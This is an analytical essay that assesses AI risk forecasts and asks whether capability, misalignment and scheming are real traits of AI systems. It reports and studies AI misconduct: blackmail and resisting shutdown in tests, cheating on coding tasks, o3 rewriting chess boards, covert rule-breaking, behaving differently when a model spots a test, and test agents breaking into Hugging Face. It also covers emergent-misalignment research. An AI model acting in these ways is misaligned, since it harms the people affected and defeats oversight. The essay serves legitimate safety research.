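Kokotajlo's forecasts are much broader. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says of his 2021 story that he "got it all right", then lists exceptions. The story predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would beat people at the strategy game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, helped write Kokotajlo's next forecast, so he is not a neutral judge. But these errors are mostly in the dates, and both events happened earlier than Kokotajlo expected.

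The next forecast, "AI 2027", appeared in April 2025. It describes AI that takes over programming, then AI research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. In one of its two endings, the AI kills nearly everyone. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote the forecast, published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which compares the forecast's predictions for 2025 with what happened.

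| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, by mid-2025 | 85% (up from 72%) | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Overall, they estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a year of the scenario took about 18 months. They judged most of the unquantified predictions to be on track, including one that AI agents would impress people in demonstrations but be unreliable in practice. Some of these deserve little credit. For example, the description of how developers train a model to follow a written specification was already accurate when the scenario came out, as the authors acknowledge.

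The 65% figure depends on how the authors grouped the predictions. Seven of the 15 measurable predictions were about computing power, so the authors averaged within each category before averaging across categories. Averaging all 15 directly gives 75%. Which version of the forecast is used matters even more. The length of programming task that AI can complete had grown at 1.04 times the pace their model predicted, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in their published graph. The two ratios differ because the graph contained an error. A critic can fairly hold the authors to the graph, since that is what readers saw.

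Forecasters in a separate survey also overestimated progress on the programming problems. They expected a score of 88% by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 81%. They underestimated the combined revenue of leading AI companies by about half. The slow progress on programming problems surprised many people, so it is only weak evidence against the particular outlook of "AI 2027".

More recent assessments disagree about the direction of the error. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. He found that experienced general forecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had done better. The leaders of AI companies were the only group that had mostly overestimated it, and they did so only slightly. Todd counts his own forecasts among the underestimates.

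By contrast, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses published figures from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. OpenAI updated its figures in November 2026. Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI or 9 minutes at Google. He calculates that "AI 2027" overestimates the length of the real tasks AI can complete at that rate by a factor of more than 100, and finds that the gap is growing.

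This is a serious problem for anyone who reads the scenario as a forecast of ordinary work. But the forecast was about performance on METR's programming tasks, and as Naam acknowledges, it came with a warning that real work might be much harder. It could be roughly right about those tasks even if they are a poor guide to real work. If they are a poor guide, that would weaken the rest of the scenario, in which AI becomes dangerous by doing real research.

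There is also some evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research. Naam reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's internal measure of capability rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. METR judged that help from AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, but the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that higher spending and other inputs could explain much of it. If AI is speeding up the research, the scenario has passed an important test, but nobody outside the companies can yet check this well.

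### What the theorists missed

Barnett and colleagues' strongest example is that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models or how readily these models would behave in a friendly way. Such behavior should have surprised anyone who had expected AI to be very hard to steer at every level of ability.

Yudkowsky admits part of the error. In the 2021 conversation, he said that the rise of deep learning and AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, had changed his mind a great deal. He had spent years arguing with the economist Robin Hanson about AI that improves itself, and had overlooked the possibility that companies could get powerful AI by using far more computing power. He called his side of the debate a correct argument about the wrong subject. An AI that escaped control might still improve itself rapidly, but AI had first become powerful through increased computing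 power.

Ngo replied that such an argument usually depends on an unstated premise that nothing else will happen to make it irrelevant. If that premise is false, the argument is wrong about the world even if every stated step is right. Yudkowsky agreed and said that people should state the premise explicitly. Ngo's point also applies to the present warnings, since another surprise could make them irrelevant. Yudkowsky accepts that this is possible but thinks it is a mistake to count on a helpful surprise.

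Defenders also distinguish between understanding what people want and wanting it. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* notes that chatbots will readily say it is harmful to encourage a user's delusions, yet some have encouraged them for hours. On this view, obedient chatbots show that AI can understand instructions, which a superintelligence could obviously do, but they don't show what a superintelligence would want.

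That distinction is fair, but the outcome still counts against the pessimists. Suppose that in 2015 a pessimist would have given a 40% chance, and an optimist 80%, that AI able to hold a conversation and write programs would usually follow instructions. The outcome then favours the optimist by 2 to 1, as much as the Olympiad result favoured Yudkowsky. These figures are guesses, because neither side seems to have written any down. Barnett and colleagues do not cite a dated forecast of their own that language models would be easy to steer.

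### Are the drives alien?

The dispute over whether Yudkowsky and Soares's six observations show "alien drives" or human vices raises the same difficulty. Neither side gave probabilities for these behaviours beforehand, so the best anyone can do now is ask what else might have produced each one.

| Observation | Another possible source |
|---|---|
| An early Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people and left itself secret notes in tests | Human writing about people and machines under threat |
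| Nine of ten models would let a person die in an invented scenario | The same |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tasks | Rewards in training for passing tests |
| Grok praised Hitler | Antisemitic writing, partly prompted by users |
| ChatGPT flattered users after an update | Rewards in training for pleasing users |
| Chatbots encouraged users' delusions | The same |

Human-like vices therefore explain some of the six cases, and badly chosen rewards explain the rest. But Yudkowsky and Soares could accept the second explanation. They suggest that ChatGPT may be pursuing some particular kind of user satisfaction, and they call a drive alien partly because nobody intended it. The two sides disagree less about these cases than about whether such a drive would lead to inhuman outcomes in a more powerful system.

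The website has better evidence of strangeness, which Barnett and colleagues do not discuss. Two chatbots that talk to each other at length can drift into gibberish. GPT-5 has written tortured prose that other models judged delightful. In the game Minecraft, a Claude model repeatedly walled players into a small box to protect them. People rarely do such things, so these cases support calling the models "alien" rather than "human". They do not show that the strangeness is dangerous, since a model can have bad taste in prose without planning harm.

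How often something happens is also more informative than whether it has ever happened. If one conversation in a million goes badly wrong, ten million conversations will include about ten such cases, and the chance of finding none is about 1 in 22,000. Somebody could therefore compile an alarming list of failures by almost any widely used AI. Most chatbots behave well most of the time, as Barnett and colleagues stress, but Yudkowsky and Soares answer that researchers could distinguish a kind AI from a strange one only under unusual conditions. To settle this, researchers would need to fix the test conditions in advance and count failures under pressure.

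An AI with alien drives might still be safe. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a writer about to join Anthropic is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that such an AI would turn down chances to take power, but still thinks it extremely dangerous to rely on this. Showing that AI drives are alien would raise the probability of disaster, but the size of that increase is a separate dispute.

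### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability did damage outside the laboratory. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack supports different conclusions depending on what the agents were trying to achieve.

The agents may have wanted only a high score in the test, as one would expect if training had rewarded them for high scores, though some people would see their behaviour as the power-seeking that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. Agents that wanted power for its own sake would have been more likely to try to keep their access or acquire resources unrelated to the test. Suppose the agents mainly looked for information about how the test was scored, and that this behaviour had a 70% chance of appearing in agents pursuing a score and a 10% chance in agents pursuing power for its own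 sake. It would then favour the explanation that they wanted a high score by 7 to 1.

Omohundro argued that machines would seek access and resources as a means to whatever they were pursuing, not that they would want power for its own sake. If the agents broke into another company's systems to get a better score, the attack is good evidence for his claim but weak evidence that AI has a lasting ambition to take control.

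Poor containment explains how the agents reached Hugging Face but not why they tried to, so it is compatible with either explanation. The incident is evidence against the assumption that a leading developer can reliably keep its agents inside a test, which matters for any forecast that relies on oversight.

### Coherent or erratic failure

Yudkowsky's theory also suggests that more capable systems should pursue their aims more consistently, including unintended ones. *The Hot Mess of AI*, a January 2026 paper by Alexander Hägele, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic, tested a related idea. They gave models the same task many times and divided the errors into two parts. Bias is the part that repeats every time, as when a clock always runs ten minutes fast. Variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. They called the share due to variance "incoherence":

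**incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)**

"The Hot Mess of AI" found that the longer a model spent reasoning or acting, the more incoherent its errors became, meaning that a larger share of them came from variance rather than bias. The effect of a model's size depended on the experiment, but in several of them larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. The paper concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

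This is evidence against the expectation that failures will become more coherent as systems become more capable, at least for the systems and tasks tested. It is weaker evidence than it appears, because incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, and that share can rise while total error falls. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 4, and a large one has 0.5 and 1. Incoherence rises from 50% to 67%, even though the large model has less of both kinds of error and is better at pursuing its goal. A repeated error on a test question also doesn't show that a model has a hidden aim.

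The Hugging Face attack looks less like an accident, because breaking into a company's systems usually takes several steps that each depend on the last. One incident can't establish a trend, but this one suggests that AI is sometimes consistent enough to carry out a harmful plan.

### From capability to catastrophe

Most of the clear successes above are about what AI can do or how soon. They support the claim that AI will become very powerful more than the claim that it will then destroy humanity. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will become very powerful, and a 10% chance that, if it does, it will destroy humanity. The total risk is 5%. If successful forecasts about capability raise the first figure to 90%, the total risk rises to 9%. Such evidence alone cannot raise it above 10%.

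People who disagree widely about how likely powerful AI is to cause catastrophe can make the same correct forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* makes a similar point about when human-level AI will arrive. People who expect it soon tend to expect faster progress on standard tests, but someone can expect the same test results and doubt that they mean much. Epoch AI describes this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, who co-wrote "AI 2027", and Mechanize, the company that Barnett and colleagues run. We could not tell from another record test score which of them is right.

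The evidence about behaviour bears more directly on catastrophe but is mixed. Models have resisted shutdown in tests and broken into a real company, but they have also followed instructions far more readily than pessimists led people to expect. Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for an event that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he too could make a surprising prediction that could fail. They found no clear disagreement of that kind that would be settled before any catastrophe.

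## Whether "general capability", "misalignment" and "scheming" name real traits of AI systems

Forecasts about how "capable" or "misaligned" AI systems will become assume that each word names a trait that systems have to varying degrees. If a word covers unrelated behaviours, as "jade" covers two minerals, a correct forecast about one of them is poor evidence about the others. AI researchers can test each word as psychologists test a supposed trait, by checking whether its measures agree with one another, diverge from measures of other traits and predict behaviour in new settings. They can also run experiments that no psychologist could, such as training several copies of a system on different texts.

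### General capability

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. Such a score means little unless models that do well on some benchmarks also do well on the rest. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) checked this on twelve benchmarks from the company Artificial Analysis's leaderboard. The benchmarks covered subjects as varied as science, programming and banking, yet scores on every pair correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79.

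Zhu then hid each of the four benchmarks meant to resemble paid work, one at a time, and tried to predict its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. The test used the 96 model versions that had results on all twelve.

| What Zhu used to predict the hidden scores | Share of the differences between models explained |
|---|---|
| Release date and scale | 46% |
| Average of the other eleven benchmarks | 77% |
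| Three separate scores drawn from the other eleven | 81% |

A single average of benchmark scores predicts results on a benchmark left out of the average very well. Three scores predicted slightly better, but only with the simpler statistical methods, which fitted best. The single average predicted better with methods based on decision trees. Other researchers have found three or eight underlying abilities in similar data, and the number depends partly on the rule they use to count them.

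Newer models may do well on many tests at once merely because more data, more computing power and better training improved unrelated skills together. Similarly, shoe size predicts children's arithmetic scores because older children have bigger feet and are better at arithmetic. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in Zhu's leading factor (the main thing the twelve benchmarks have in common). When Zhu removed the effect of date, that factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the estimate was so uncertain that the true fall could be zero.

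In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) separated a model's ability from its size instead of its date. According to Zhu, removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns also found that separating size and ability predicted unfamiliar scores better than an approach based on how performance grows with scale. Some common ability therefore seems to remain after allowing for date or size, but it is weaker than the raw correlations suggest.

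The 77% also slightly overstates how well the single score predicts, because when Zhu hid one of the four work benchmarks, the other three were still among the eleven. Hiding all four together would have been a harder test. Epoch AI's index uses a different formula from Zhu's average, so its figure could be higher or lower. These are also all predictions from one test to another, and Naam's estimates of how AI performs on the ordinary work of OpenAI and Google staff suggest that test results don't carry over directly to jobs.

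### Misalignment that spreads

In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, giving it further training on a small set of examples, in this case 6,000 samples of computer code with undisclosed security flaws. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. Its answers included instructions for users to electrocute themselves, suggestions of violence as a way to make quick cash, and arguments for wiping out humanity. On eight selected questions it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did.

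Betley and colleagues trained one comparison model on secure code and another on the same insecure code, but with users who gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as a security class. Neither became broadly misaligned. The implied intention to harm the user therefore seemed to matter, since insecure code alone was not enough to cause the change.

Training a model to write bad code can also make it recommend violence, which researchers call emergent misalignment. We would expect this if "misalignment" named a real kind, whose members share a cause, but not if it were only a label for a list of separate faults. Later experiments are better evidence than the first, because by then researchers had reason to predict that the misbehaviour would spread and could have been wrong. It has also spread in models trained on bad medical and financial advice, and in models rewarded for cheating on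 harmless tasks. The cheating experiments suggest that badly chosen rewards and human-like vices, which looked like rival explanations of the misbehaviour on Yudkowsky and Soares's list, may be connected.

Another possibility is that fine-tuning simply damages a model. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trained a small model on data that was odd but harmless. The model gave misaligned answers 5.88% of the time after training on unpopular tastes in art and design, and 4.52% of the time after training on toilet humour. They also had different AI judges re-score the same answers from fine-tuned models. The misaligned share ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and on how it treated borderline scores. A rate of 5% after harmful training is therefore weak evidence that the model has become misaligned.

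Some rates are much higher. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised the misalignment rate of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B from 0% to about 41%.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough comparison so far in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 harmful datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, excluding test questions on the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained models on the same questions with good answers, and these models hardly changed. This is strong evidence that damage from fine-tuning is not the whole explanation. In the table, 0 means no change from the original model and 1 means the worst possible result.

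| Model | Average change | Change in deception | Change in flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |

The effect is far from universal. Qwen3.8 barely changed, perhaps because the fine-tuning method applied to only part of its unusual design. Ministral changed most but also lost about seven percentage points of general ability, so some of its decline may be due to general damage. The insecure code that started this research produced an average misaligned rate of 0.00 across the eight models on the original eight questions.

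The behaviours also did not move together as closely as we would expect from a single trait. Gemma-4 became more deceptive but hardly worse in other ways. However, deception was already common before the training, so it had less room to rise, which makes the change look larger on this scale. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misaligned rates on the original questions. In 68% of the pairs, the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, so a single rate roughly measures how much a model has changed but doesn't identify which behaviours changed.

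### A character inside the model

Borsboom and his colleagues required a trait to cause the scores that are supposed to measure it. This is hard to test in people, but researchers can change an AI model's internal activity while it runs, which is called steering, and see how its answers change.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI separated a model's internal activity into many features and looked for ones that could produce misalignment. The most effective one was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. When they strengthened it in a normal model, the model became misaligned without any harmful training.

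In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the work on four models from outside OpenAI. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in normal models and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. They searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found stories about villains and domination.

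This is better evidence for a shared cause than any number of correlated test scores, but there seems to be more than one cause. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that harmful training also weakens other features, and that restoring some of them makes a model behave well again. In the Llama experiment, harmful training lowered an honesty score from 56% to 46%. Steering the model towards honesty raised it to 75% or more, above its original level, but the rate of misaligned answers fell only from 41% to between 21% and 24%, so dishonesty and harmful advice evidently share only some of their causes.

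Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) are the most sceptical. In *An Emergent Mirage*, they reproduced emergent misalignment in one model, Qwen2.5-14B. At first, training on 40 examples of good financial advice seemed to reverse the misalignment and make the model immune to further bad training. But the good answers were longer than the bad ones, and the immunity disappeared once the lengths were matched. They also found that a sudden internal shift, which earlier researchers had linked to the onset of misalignment, did not reliably accompany it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) replies that the difference in length was in Rao and colleagues' own good answers, not in the data of earlier studies, so correcting it removes the immunity but not the misalignment. That seems right, but the episode shows how easily a trivial feature of the data, such as answer length,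 can be mistaken for evidence about a model's character.

Rao and colleagues also found that harmful training made the model answer innocent questions badly but had little effect on how it handled harmful requests. This is some evidence that volunteering bad advice is a different trait from willingness to help a criminal.

The uneven spread is partly predictable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on a question before the harmful training helped predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards.

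These experiments support a somewhat different concept from the one in most warnings about AI, which are about unintended aims. A model that has taken on the role of a villain says villainous things, but it may not be pursuing a goal. Researchers who treat that role as a hidden goal could be making the same kind of mistake as the chemists who believed in phlogiston.

### Scheming and the talking apes

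Scheming requires more than misalignment, because a scheming system must also hide its aims so that it can pursue them later. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares the search for scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Her trainers took this as a new phrase, but nobody had counted how often apes produced meaningless combinations of signs.

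The psychologist Herbert Terrace had hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim, would one day work as an interpreter. He recorded every session, counted the signs, and found that the trainers were prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's famous "sentence" of 16 signs was a string of repeated demands for an orange. After Terrace published his results, funding for the field collapsed.

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, see the same faults in research on scheming.

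| Fault | Research on apes | Research on scheming |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on anecdotes | Washoe's "water bird" | GPT-4 pretended to be blind so that a hired worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots |
| Missing controls | Trainers prompted Nim unawares | A model that researchers told to give wrong answers gave them |
| No clear theory | Nobody had said what would count as language | Nobody has said how scheming differs from following conflicting instructions |
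| Over-reading | Requests for food passed for sentences | Researchers write that models "understand that they are scheming" |

The full story about GPT-4 is less impressive, because a researcher suggested hiring the worker and did the web browsing for the model. Summerfield and colleagues also point out that many scenarios are alarming mainly because of their plot. If researchers tell a model to recommend one dessert and then tell it that another is better, nobody worries when its answers switch between the two. If they tell it to finish a task no matter what and also to let itself be shut down, the same inconsistency gets called "resisting shutdown". In the well-known blackmail test, the researchers had closed off other ways for the model to reach its goal.

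Summerfield and colleagues don't claim that AI systems cannot scheme, and they accept some of the findings. In one study, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its chess games against a strong program, which is hard to attribute to chance. The comparison with apes is also limited because AI models improve every few months, unlike chimpanzees learning language, so a fair conclusion about the models of 2025 may not hold for later ones.

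### What controlled studies found

A later investigation supported the critics. Researchers had reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism even when instructed to allow it. According to Gupta and colleagues, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda found that much of this behaviour came from ambiguous instructions and incentives to finish the task, not from a wish to survive.

The best answer to the critics came in September 2025 from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. They counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, in 26 sets of tests unlike the training. After they trained o3 to reason about a written rule against such actions, its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. The study had a baseline, a count and an intervention, most of what Summerfield and colleagues had asked for. The result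 shows that covert actions are real behaviours that training can reduce across many settings. But it does not show that one hidden trait produced them all, because a general rule against secrecy could reduce many unrelated kinds of secrecy.

*SchemeArena* (2026), a set of tests, goes further in separating causes. It varies one feature of a scenario at a time, so researchers who find a high rate of scheming can ask which feature produced it. It also tests separately whether a model schemes of its own accord and whether it can scheme when given guidance. Finally, it checks whether models that reason about scheming go on to act, and whether models ever scheme without such reasoning.

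### When a model recognises a test

Terrace's trainers gave Nim cues by accident, and researchers may do the same to AI models. If a model can tell a test from ordinary use, its test results may not predict what it will do elsewhere. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. In the experiments by Apollo Research and OpenAI, models that recognised a test took fewer covert actions, so part of the fall in covert actions from 13% to 0.4% may be because the models got better at recognising tests.

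*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained to produce a marker when it seemed to be under evaluation. Adding a line saying that the scenario was not an evaluation cut the marker almost to zero. A line saying that the model was in ordinary use had much less effect, perhaps because developers can also test a system that is in use.

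Summerfield and colleagues object to describing this as a model "knowing" that researchers are testing it. A program that sorts photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes does not know whether its own computer is indoors. The objection is fair, but a model can behave differently in tests without self-knowledge, simply by responding to some feature that tests have in common. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a model that responds to such features by accident from one that uses them to pursue different aims in different settings, and argues that no result inside the test can tell the two apart. More tests of the same kind would not help, as with the concealing system in the earlier calculation.

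Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) proposes that some models act out misalignment because the researchers seem to want it. The horse Clever Hans similarly appeared to do arithmetic by stamping until a cue in his trainer's breathing prompted him to stop. In an OpenAI model, steering with features linked to flattery increased recognition of tests about as much as steering with features linked to scheming, and a measure that rises equally with both cannot be used to distinguish them.

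### Predictions that models have read

AI models learn from text that includes decades of predictions about AI. If a model resists shutdown because its training text included predictions that AI would do so, those predictions have helped to make themselves true, as a rumour that a bank will fail can cause a bank run.

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of resisting shutdown in a test if goal-directed training produces such resistance. If it does not, the chance is 10% for a model trained on no text about the idea and 40% for one trained on a great deal of it. Observing resistance then gives a likelihood ratio of 6 for the first model but only 1.5 for the second. Almost all existing models have been trained on a great deal of such text.

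In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested how much training text about AI affects a model's behavior. They trained four small language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words) each. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus millions of invented articles and stories, about 1% of the total. AI systems behaved badly in one model's invented documents and well in the other's. The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. The scenarios came in two sets, and the invented documents covered situations like those in only one set.

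| What the model read | Misaligned choices, scenarios like those in the documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text and stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text and stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Training on text about AI clearly changed what these models chose. But a model that picked at random would make the misaligned choice 50% of the time, so the models that scored 45% and 51% may have had little tendency either way. The extra stories of bad behaviour also had no effect on the second set of questions. So the evidence that good examples help is much stronger than the evidence that stories of bad behaviour do harm.

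Developers normally train a model further before releasing it, to make it helpful and safe. After this further training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model first trained on ordinary text still made the misaligned choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one first trained on text about well-behaved AI. Surprisingly, the model first trained on extra stories of bad behaviour now did better than the one trained on ordinary text, perhaps because later training can more easily correct behaviour that a model has learned to represent clearly. Tice and colleagues trained only one model for each main condition. All four were far too small to carry out a plot, and their scores measure only which action a model picks in a written test.

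The filtered model is a first attempt to separate Omohundro's explanation of resistance to shutdown from the explanation that models imitate stories. Between 22% and 31% of its choices were still misaligned, although its training data contained very little about AI. But the data contained plenty about people who lie and seek power, which the model could have been imitating. Even if imitation fully explained the behaviour, it would still be dangerous.

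### Which of the concepts track something real

"General capability" names a real trait of AI systems, at least for the kinds of task that people put in benchmarks. A model's average score across several benchmarks predicts most of the differences between models on a benchmark left out of the average, and release date does not fully explain this. I would change my mind if the average stopped predicting the left-out score among models released within a few months of one another, because "capable" would then mean little more than "recent". If the average failed to predict success at real jobs, I would keep the concept but limit it to benchmark-like tasks.

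The concept of misalignment tracks something real in one area. Training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers makes it behave badly in other areas too, while training it on good answers to the same questions does not, and changing a few internal features can turn the bad behaviour on or off. But the behaviours are only partly correlated, and nobody has shown that the same features cause cheating on tests, flattery and the attack on Hugging Face. If suppressing the villainous character also stopped those failures in models that had no deliberately harmful training, the case that misalignment is a single trait would be much stronger. If those failures continued unchanged, "misalignment" would be closer to "jade", a useful word that covers several different things.

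The evidence for the separate behaviours associated with scheming is stronger than the evidence for scheming itself. Models deceive, break rules covertly and respond to signs that they are being tested, but flattery, role-play and unclear instructions can each produce some of this. The Hugging Face agents carried out a harmful plan with many steps, but that does not show they were hiding a lasting aim. To establish scheming, researchers would need to find an aim they had not supplied, which the same model pursued across very different settings and concealed only when concealment helped. They would also need to be able to weaken that aim by intervening inside the model, and see all its effects weaken together. Researchers should drop the concept for those models, as Terrace dropped his hopes for Nim, if well-controlled searches kept tracing the behaviour to the prompt or to a tendency to please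 the user.
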